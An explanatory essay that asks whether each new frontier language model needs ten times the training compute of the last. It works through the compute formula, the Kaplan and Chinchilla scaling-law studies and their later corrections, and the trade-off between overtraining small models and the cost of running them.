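# Does the next frontier AI model need ten times the training compute? The evidence on compute, parameters and data

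## Training compute, parameters and data: the terms of the question

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it is the usual measure of the size of a training effort, and larger efforts have tended to produce better models. Forecasts of AI progress have therefore often assumed that each new generation of frontier models, the most capable of their time, needs about ten times the training compute of the last. That would limit progress to the rate at which companies can buy chips and build data centres. If the assumption is wrong, models can improve a good deal while the training compute for each one stays flat or even shrinks.

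### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, which are called its parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and averages about three quarters of an English word. The ratio depends on the text and on the software that splits it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 0.7 words per token.

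Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each position in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. All later training is post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides training the same way. Since late 2024, a growing share of post-training has been reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a program can grade and the training software adjusts the parameters to make highly graded attempts more likely. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka writes that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

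Loss is the measure of how badly a model predicts. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives the following probabilities to the words that actually come next (the numbers are invented):

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
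| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.61. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 and was otherwise the same would have a loss of 2.07. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero on real text, because more than one next word is often plausible, such as "cheese" instead of "chocolate". Researchers call this unavoidable part the irreducible loss. They also call loss "log-perplexity", because raising the number *e* to the power of the loss gives a quantity called perplexity. The perplexity here is about 13.6, so the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens.

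Researchers measure loss on text held back from training so that memorised passages don't make the result look better than it should. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is different from how well it performs any task. Raschka stresses this difference but finds it "fascinating" how well loss still tracks the performance users perceive.

### Counting the operations

A short formula gives a good estimate of the compute that pretraining takes:

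C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explain where the six comes from. When a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have changed the loss. It takes about twice as many operations, 4N, because it calculates one set of quantities for the parameters and another for the signals between the model's layers. Together, the two passes require about 6N operations per token.

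The formula omits some computation, the largest share of which is usually the part of the attention mechanism (the component that relates each token to earlier ones) that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because it stays small as long as the model's internal width is much greater than a twelfth of that length in tokens. Meta used 8,000-token stretches for most of Llama 3's pretraining. A twelfth of that is under 700, and large models are many thousands wide.

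Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's paper, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.8e25 (3.8 × 10^25) FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this formula gives 3.15e23 FLOP, close to the 3.14e23 that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists.

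The formula needs an adjustment for some models. Llama 3.1 405B is "dense", which means that every parameter works on every token. In a mixture of experts, much of the model consists of separate blocks, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The idle blocks take up memory but perform no operations, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters, those that work on any one token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to Trinity Large, an openly released model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3e24 FLOP, about a twenty-ninth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Putting all 400 billion parameters into the formula would overstate the figure at about 4e25, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B took.

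| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1e23 | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.325 trillion | 5.5e23 | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6e23 | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3e24 | *UberWeb* |
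| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7e24 | *UberWeb* |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8e25 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |

Because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, a smaller model does not necessarily take less compute to train. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla took nearly the same compute, though Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B took more than five times as much compute as GPT-3, though GPT-3 has about 22 times as many parameters. When a small model matches a large one, comparing their compute therefore requires knowing how many tokens each was trained on.

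Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so a developer can divide a tenfold increase between them in many ways. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article on the OpenAI model of that name, reasoned from unofficial estimates that the model had about five times the parameters of GPT-4 and twice the data, which makes ten times the compute. An even split would be a little over three times each. Both splits use the same compute, and only experiments can show which would produce the better model.

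The formula C ≈ 6ND covers only pretraining. For years this hardly mattered, because most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind AI models. The omission matters more with reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate attempts, at about 2N operations per token, before it can learn from them. Epoch AI also raises the question of whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that writes practice text for it, which has no settled answer.

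### OpenAI's version numbers and the factor of ten

The expectation of tenfold steps comes largely from how OpenAI numbered its models. Up to GPT-4, each whole number meant roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. A half number meant half that step, which is a factor of ten because the steps multiply. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described the numbering in similar terms to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, on the day GPT-4.5 came out. Chen compared the new model with the earlier step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and placed it at "that next order of magnitude", meaning a factor of ten. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) stated the expectation more strongly: "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities."

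Chen's explanation counted improvements in efficiency along with compute. Researchers describe such improvements with a compute multiplier, the factor by which a better method or dataset cuts the compute needed for the same result. Ten times the operations would count as an order of magnitude, and on one reading of Chen's explanation, so would four times the operations with a method two and a half times as efficient. A forecaster who treats the second case as a tenfold rise in compute will overestimate how many chips it takes.

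Forecasters still extended the pattern, sometimes in dollars. The Astral Codex Ten post *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion* put training costs at about $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4, and guessed $2.5 billion for GPT-5, a figure it called extremely unreliable. It then assumed a thirtyfold rise with each new GPT number, which gave $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7.

The numbering also didn't specify how often new models would appear. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, calculates that making each model 100 times larger than the last requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year if models come every two years, and about fivefold if they come every three. GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025 by using less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Even the earlier models couldn't show that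 the extra compute was necessary, because the pattern only reflected how much OpenAI had chosen to use while its supply of chips was growing fast enough to allow it.

### What "needs" can mean

The claim that the next model needs ten times the compute can be read in at least three ways, and evidence for one reading can be irrelevant to another.

The claim that the next frontier model needs ten times the training compute may refer to training with an unchanged recipe. A developer keeps the same design, kind of data and training method, and asks how much more compute will lower the loss by a given amount. Researchers answer with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. On the one that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, whatever the starting point. People in the field count in factors of ten rather than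 operations added because the same proportional cut in loss always takes the same multiple of compute. The choice of ten is arbitrary. On the same curve, three times the compute cuts the loss by about 5 per cent, and anyone who counts that as a new generation needs only three times the compute.

The compute in the formula is not the same as the cost of training. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, calls it "logical compute", an abstraction that leaves out much of how the work is done, and argues that the practical burden depends on efficiency as well as on the curve. Efficiency gains can therefore make each step along the curve cheaper while the curve itself still holds.

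The statement may instead mean that no developer can produce the most capable model of its day without a training run about ten times as large as the previous leader's. Under this reading, the training recipe can change, so a better dataset or post-training method can replace some of the compute. Epoch AI observes that the models with the most training compute have not always performed best, so "frontier model" has to mean a model near the top in capability, not in compute.

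The claim that the next model needs ten times the compute may instead be a forecast of spending. A company that has acquired more chips may well train its next model with ten times the compute even if three times would have been enough to beat its rivals. A tenfold increase is therefore only weak evidence that the extra compute was needed, though it is good evidence of the company's budget.

All three can differ in a single case. Suppose a developer finds a method that gets the same result from a tenth of the compute. It could match its old model with a far smaller run, or take the lead with a run no larger than the last. Further gains under the new method might still require ten times the compute per step, as they did under the old one. With the chips already in place, the developer might use ten times the compute anyway and pull further ahead.

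Each reading concerns the final training run, the one that produces the finished model. That run accounts for a small part of what developers spend on R&D compute, which also covers experiments, trial runs and models that are never released. Using press reports and projections, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It thinks the final run for GPT-4.5 cost a little under $500 million, roughly a tenth of the 2024 figure. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to neither training runs nor inference (running finished models for users). A model can therefore cost more to develop than its predecessor even if its final run cost less, as Epoch AI thinks was probably the case with GPT-5.

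### The dispute

Doubts about ever larger training runs made headlines in the autumn of 2024, as Transformer recounts, and grew when GPT-4.5 came out the following February and disappointed many people. Sceptics say that ever larger pretraining runs no longer improve models enough to justify their cost. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) cited enormous costs, a dwindling supply of good data and diminishing returns, and reported that the industry was looking for other ways to improve its models. Others say that growth in the largest runs has only paused, because developers ran short of chips just as reinforcement learning offered cheaper gains. They expect it to resume once new data centres open and those gains run out. Chen disputed that returns had diminished at all, telling Kantrowitz that OpenAI was "seeing the same returns" as before.

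The argument was still going in November 2026, when Raschka took newly published loss figures from OpenAI as confirmation that pretraining had not stalled. Raschka also wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in loss came from more compute and how much from a better training recipe.

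## Experiments on dividing a compute budget between parameters and data

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can use it to train a large model on relatively little text or a smaller model on more. To find the best split, researchers fit scaling laws to many small runs that vary in model size and amount of text, then extrapolate to larger runs that are too expensive to repeat. They keep the rest of the training method as constant as they can, so the same experiments also measure how much ten times the compute improves a model without other advances.

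### The 2020 advice: mostly larger models

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For each amount of compute, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss. The best size rose steeply with compute, and the best amount of data rose slowly (the sign ∝ means "in proportion to"):

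N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would use 5.4 times as many parameters (10^0.73) and 1.9 times as many tokens (10^0.27). With a hundred times the compute, the factors would be 29 and 3.5.

The rule follows from the finding that larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens, which led Kaplan and colleagues to suggest that big models "may be more important than big data". It was therefore efficient to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off. They calculated that training should stop when the loss was about 10 per cent above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with the usual practice of training a smaller model to within about 2 per cent of its eventual loss, this took 2.7 times the parameters but 65 per cent less compute for the same result.

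Developers followed the advice, and the largest dense models grew from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in 2020 to 530 billion in Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG. But developers still trained most of these models on roughly 300 billion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview of the field, puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two tokens per parameter.

The 2020 paper also warned that its own formulas would eventually conflict. If data grew as slowly as the rule recommended, the loss predicted from compute would drop below the lowest loss that so little data could support. The two curves crossed at about 1e24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one of them had to fail by that point. Kaplan and colleagues described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, released later the same year, was trained with about a third of that compute.

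### Chinchilla and the case for more data

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied the same question with larger models and got a different answer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split between parameters and data in three ways.

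"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" first trained models of several sizes, each for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it then identified the run with the lowest loss so far.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also reports an experiment with fixed compute budgets. For each of nine budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP, models of many sizes were trained on as many tokens as the budget allowed. Plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve for each budget, and the lowest point is the best size for that budget. Models to the left of it are too small to make good use of the data, and models to the right use up the compute before training on enough data.

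The last method was to fit one formula for the loss to all the runs together. The table compares the resulting exponents with those from 2020 and shows what each implies for a tenfold increase in compute.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Parameters at 10× compute | Tokens at 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4× | 1.9× |
| Lowest loss along training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
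| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1× | 3.2× |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9× | 3.5× |

In all three DeepMind estimates, parameters and data grow at about the same rate. The fixed-budget method gave similar exponents on two other datasets, one of web text and one of code. In a direct test at 1e21 FLOP, the team trained a model with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size given by the 2020 rule, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

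Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction at the scale of a frontier model. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly all the tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0, and did better in 51 of the subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of tests, it averaged 65.1 per cent against 54.4. It also had lower loss on every part of a large mixed collection of text, but the team gave this result less weight because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data, which was more likely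 to include the test passages.

The comparison was flawed because Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and stored its parameters at higher precision during training. In a trial with a model of 680 million parameters, these changes alone lowered the loss, so they account for some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't train a model of Gopher's size with the new settings, which would have separated the two effects. The evidence for the equal split rests more on the hundreds of small runs, and Chinchilla shows that the result from those runs still held at a budget about 200 times the largest of the nine budgets.

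### The formula for loss

The formula that the DeepMind team fitted is now the standard one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as before. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs.

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, because N parameters can only approximate the perfect predictor, even with unlimited training. B/D^β is the penalty for limited training, because the model has seen only a sample of text and has been adjusted a limited number of times. The exponents α and β set how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow. The two penalties make up the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove.

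The best split follows from this formula and the cost of training, C = 6ND. A fixed budget C leaves D = C/6N tokens for a model of N parameters, so the loss depends only on the choice of N:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

Increasing N makes the middle term smaller and the last one larger. The loss is lowest where these effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

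Multiplying through by N and putting D back in gives a simpler condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, in other words, 1 per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1 per cent more tokens. If the first would help more, the model is too small for its data, and if the second would help more, it is too large. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

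If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens each grow with the square root of compute. A developer with 100 times the compute would then use 10 times as many parameters and 10 times as many tokens.

### Correcting the fit

DeepMind's results were inconsistent. The two methods that didn't use the fitted formula gave an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the formula gave about 70. The team trained Chinchilla at the lower ratio.

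In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI traced the problem to how the formula was fitted. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a published chart, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They dropped five outliers with very little data for their size and refitted the formula to the other 240.

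They found two errors. The DeepMind paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The formula raises numbers in the hundreds of billions to the power β, so even this small change inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The more serious error was in the software that searched for the best constants. It averaged the formula's errors across runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the search stopped early. The DeepMind team confirmed this.

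The early stop also explained why some results were suspiciously precise. The original paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

| Constant | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
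| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. It also shows that small runs give only a rough estimate of the best ratio for large ones. At 1e26 FLOP and above, the data are consistent with ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 1e26 FLOP, that range runs from a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens to one with 650 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens.

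### The value of a tenfold increase

With the refitted exponents, the optimal model for ten times the compute has 3.3 times as many parameters and trains on 3.1 times as many tokens. The reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^(−0.178), so ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.66, a cut of about a third.

The next table applies the refitted formula to four budgets, each ten times the last. The second is Chinchilla's.

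| Compute (FLOP) | Best parameters | Best tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9e22 | 22 billion | 0.44 trillion | 0.236 | 2.053 |
| 5.9e23 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5.9e24 | 238 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 5.9e25 | 774 billion | 12.7 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |

Each tenfold step removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the gains shrink. The first step lowers the loss by 0.079, the next by 0.053 and the last by 0.035. The step up from Chinchilla's budget cuts the total loss by only 2.7 per cent.

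That looks much worse than the 11 per cent per tenfold step on the 2020 curve, but the 2020 formula, unlike this one, has no irreducible term. Its curve therefore falls towards zero by the same percentage at every step, which can't continue on real text. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, recommend that researchers always include the irreducible term, and give its absence as one reason the two studies reported different returns to compute.

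On the refitted formula, tripling the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 18 per cent, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute. The one-third cut from a tenfold increase is approximate. The original constants give 30 per cent, and the estimate of E, the irreducible loss, has a standard error of 0.03, which is a fifth of the reducible loss at Chinchilla's scale.

Correcting a bad split also lowers the loss, but this is a one-time gain. According to the refitted formula, the best split would need only about half the compute to reach the same loss as a run with Gopher's size and data. Smaller mistakes waste much less compute. A model twice or half the best size, trained on as many tokens as the budget allows, does only as well as the best split would with about 15 per cent less compute. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly found that, on their formula, models from 0.6 to 2.2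 times the best size needed at most 20 per cent more compute. Developers can therefore choose a somewhat smaller model, for example to make it cheaper to run, with little increase in loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss within a fixed training budget.

### Why the 2020 and 2022 results differed

For a large run, the two rules give very different models. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error in the 2020 rule mainly to the learning rate, the size of the optimiser's adjustments to the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The 2020 team used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, and treated losses from partway through a run as the final losses of shorter runs. Those losses were too high because the learning rate hadn't yet come down.

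Two studies in 2024 found that this made little difference. Pearce and Song looked at how the 2020 team had counted parameters. A language model has a table, called the embedding, that turns each token in its vocabulary into a list of numbers. The 2020 team left the embedding out of its counts of both parameters and compute because the trends looked cleaner without it. The embedding is a tiny share of a large model's parameters, but it often made up most of the parameters in the small models of 2020.

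By the relationship that Pearce and Song fitted, a model with 1 million parameters outside the embedding has about 5.7 million in all, and a model with 100 million outside the embedding has about 122 million. Someone who ignores the embedding therefore sees a hundredfold increase in size when the real increase is about 21-fold. This makes the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it does.

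To test whether leaving out the embedding parameters was enough to explain the gap, they used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models in the 2020 size range, then analysed the curves without those parameters. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to the 0.73 found in 2020. They then trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

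Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 set-up as closely as they could and then corrected one thing at a time. They used more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table shows their exponents for one of their two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
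| 2020 set-up reproduced | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer counted | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 |

(Their starting point is above 0.73 because the 2020 paper also reported an exponent of 0.88, before a correction for batch size.)

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count underestimates the compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models in the experiment and 90 per cent for the smallest. The warm-up is an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero. In 2020 it lasted 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, which was longer than the best total training length for some small models. These small models needed extra data to finish the warm-up, which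 made data look more useful at small scales than it was and hid how much more data larger models needed.

The final correction was mostly to the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between adjustments to its parameters. With the large batches used in 2020, small models of the best size for their compute budget got only a few hundred adjustments per run. Once Porian and colleagues tuned batch size and related settings, they matched the Chinchilla exponent without lowering the learning rate at all.

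The two studies attribute different shares of the gap to counting and to training settings, but both found that the errors were largest in the smallest models and skewed the whole trend. Their results explain why the 2020 extrapolation went wrong, but both studies also used small models, so they don't guarantee that the Chinchilla extrapolation is right at 1e26 FLOP.

### The 2026 challenge to the formula

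In August 2026 a team at Meta questioned the shape of the Chinchilla formula itself. Because it adds separate penalties for parameters and data, it assumes that an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one trained on the same text. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the benefits depend on each other: growing the model and the data together lowers the loss more than the separate effects would suggest. Their formula has one extra constant, k:

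L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Any other value makes the benefit of more data depend on the size of the model. The team fitted both versions to Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs, and to 134 runs of their own. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45. Letting k vary reduced the average error in the predicted loss from 1.48 to 0.47 per cent on Farseer runs with larger models than any used in the fit, and from 1.98 to 0.88 per cent on runs with more data.

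Raising the sum of the penalties to a power doesn't change which split makes that sum smallest, so the derivation of the best split still holds. But the fitted values of A, B, α and β change, so the recommended split does too. Extrapolated to 2e25 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula fitted to the Farseer runs gives about 380 tokens per parameter, or a model of 94 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. The new formula gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, or roughly 290 to 410 billion parameters and 8 to 12 trillion tokens. When Videau and colleagues estimated the best split by smoothing the measured losses, without assuming a formula, they also got 20 to 40.

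The 380 figure comes from fitting the old formula to new data and doesn't justify abandoning the old rule of thumb. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to DeepMind's runs give about 17 tokens per parameter at 2e25 FLOP, near the bottom of the new range.

The extrapolation is also longer than Videau and colleagues suggest. They describe 2e25 FLOP as one order of magnitude beyond their data, but the largest run in the main Farseer set used 4.1e21, almost 5,000 times less. Even the seven larger runs they held out for testing used at most about 7e22 each. On those seven, the new formula was barely more accurate than the old one, with an average error of 2.31 per cent against 2.46 per cent. It did far better on the three largest of the team's own runs, with an average error of 0.70 per cent against 5.17 per cent.

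Other results in the paper suggest that the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the training recipe. As compute grows, the best ratio falls on the Farseer runs but rises on Meta's own runs. On DeepMind's original data, k is about 0.77 and the two formulas are about equally accurate. The team suggests that differences in data and training settings between the runs account for some of the variation. A developer planning a large run therefore couldn't safely borrow a ratio from another recipe and would have to repeat the experiments with its own.

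The estimated benefit of a tenfold increase in compute also depends on the formula. Fitted to Meta's own runs, the Chinchilla formula implies that ten times the compute removes about 31 per cent of the loss above a floor of 1.75, while the new formula implies about 21 per cent of the loss above a floor of 1.14. Both fit the measured runs to within 1 per cent on average, so their predictions differ mainly for much larger runs, where the Chinchilla formula predicts that the loss levels off sooner. Videau and colleagues warn that none of their runs is large enough to show where the floor is.

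### From loss to capability

These controlled experiments are good evidence about returns under a fixed recipe. Several teams have repeated them on different data, and the results agree that each equal cut in the reducible loss, whatever the exact percentage, takes a multiple of the previous compute. If "the next generation" means a third less reducible loss from the same dense design, data and training method, it needs roughly ten times the compute. By design, the experiments do not test improvements to the recipe, which change the constants in the formula.

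These experiments can't establish that a one-third reduction in reducible loss makes a model a new generation. Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, writing that smooth improvement in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared it with economic growth, which is smooth overall but doesn't show which particular technologies are behind it.

Chinchilla and Gopher illustrate how loosely loss and benchmark scores are connected. The refitted formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 0.026 below Gopher's, half the reduction that a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's compute budget would bring. Yet Chinchilla's MMLU average is 7.6 points higher, enough to beat what forecasters had expected of the best model more than a year later. The improvement varied by subject. Chinchilla scored 14 points higher than Gopher on anatomy and 13 points higher on international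 law, but the same on machine learning and 5 points lower on college mathematics.

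## Experiments on small models trained long, sparse models and repeated data

The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but developers also have to pay to run the model afterwards. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a model with half the parameters costs about half as much to run. The same saving applies when a model generates attempts in reinforcement learning. Developers therefore often overtrain, which means training a model smaller than the compute-optimal size on far more text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for a compute-optimal model.

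An overtrained model has fewer parameters than a compute-optimal model with the same loss, but it takes more compute to train.

### The exchange rate between size and training compute

The loss formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of shrinking a model. At the best split of compute between parameters and data, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the penalty for limited size makes up β/(α+β) of the reducible loss. With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, this share is 51.3 per cent, and the penalty for limited data is the other 48.7 per cent.

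Now multiply the number of parameters by k and the number of tokens by m. The loss stays the same if

0.513 × k^(−0.348) + 0.487 × m^(−0.366) = 1

For a model of half the best size, k is 0.5 and the first term rises to 0.652. The data penalty then has to fall from 0.487 to 0.348, which requires 2.5 times as many tokens. Training half the parameters on 2.5 times the tokens uses 1.26 times the compute. The table gives results for other sizes.

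| Model size relative to the best split | Tokens needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.5× | 1.26× |
| 1/3 | 6.3× | 2.1× |
| 1/4 | 18× | 4.5× |
| 1/5 | 70× | 14× |
| 1/6 | 710× | 120× |
| Below about 1/7 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

A model half the compute-optimal size needs little extra compute to reach the same loss, but the extra compute rises steeply as the model shrinks further. At roughly a seventh of the optimal size, the loss from the model's limited size alone equals the original model's entire reducible loss, so even unlimited text can't make up the difference. The compute budget doesn't appear in the equation, so the same ratios apply to large and small runs.

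By this formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 0.64 trillion. The smaller model takes 7.2e23 FLOP to train and the larger one 1.3e23. Meta's choice of the smaller model therefore used about five and a half times the training compute, but cut the compute needed to generate each token by about three quarters.

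The limit of a seventh holds only for a fixed recipe. With better data or a better design, a new model can match an old one many times its size. The limit also depends heavily on the fitted exponents. With DeepMind's original exponents, a quarter-size model needs 2.9 times the compute instead of 4.5, and the smallest workable model is about a tenth of the best size.

### Counting the cost of use

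How far to shrink a model depends on how much people will use it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the operations for running the model to those for training it:

total compute = 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

They then looked for the model size that minimises this total for a given loss. The developer has to forecast demand before training starts, and the calculation assumes that users send the same number of requests to any two models of equal quality.

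In one example, a developer plans a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead reaches the same quality with 17 per cent less total compute. For a 30-billion-parameter model expected to process 10 trillion tokens, the best replacement is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which uses 28 per cent less total compute.

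Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants. With the refitted constants, a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model needs less training data, so running it accounts for more of the total compute and the saving is larger. All four models in the next table have the same predicted loss, and each processes 10 trillion tokens after training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute in use (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
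|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 0.58 trillion | 1.0e23 | 6.0e23 | 7.0e23 |
| 15 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.3e23 | 3.0e23 | 4.3e23 |
| 12 billion | 2.3 trillion | 1.6e23 | 2.4e23 | 4.0e23 |
| 7.5 billion | 10.3 trillion | 4.6e23 | 1.5e23 | 6.1e23 |

The model with 12 billion parameters needs the least compute for training and use combined, 43 per cent less than the largest model, although training it takes about 60 per cent more. Shrinking the model further adds more compute in training than it saves in use.

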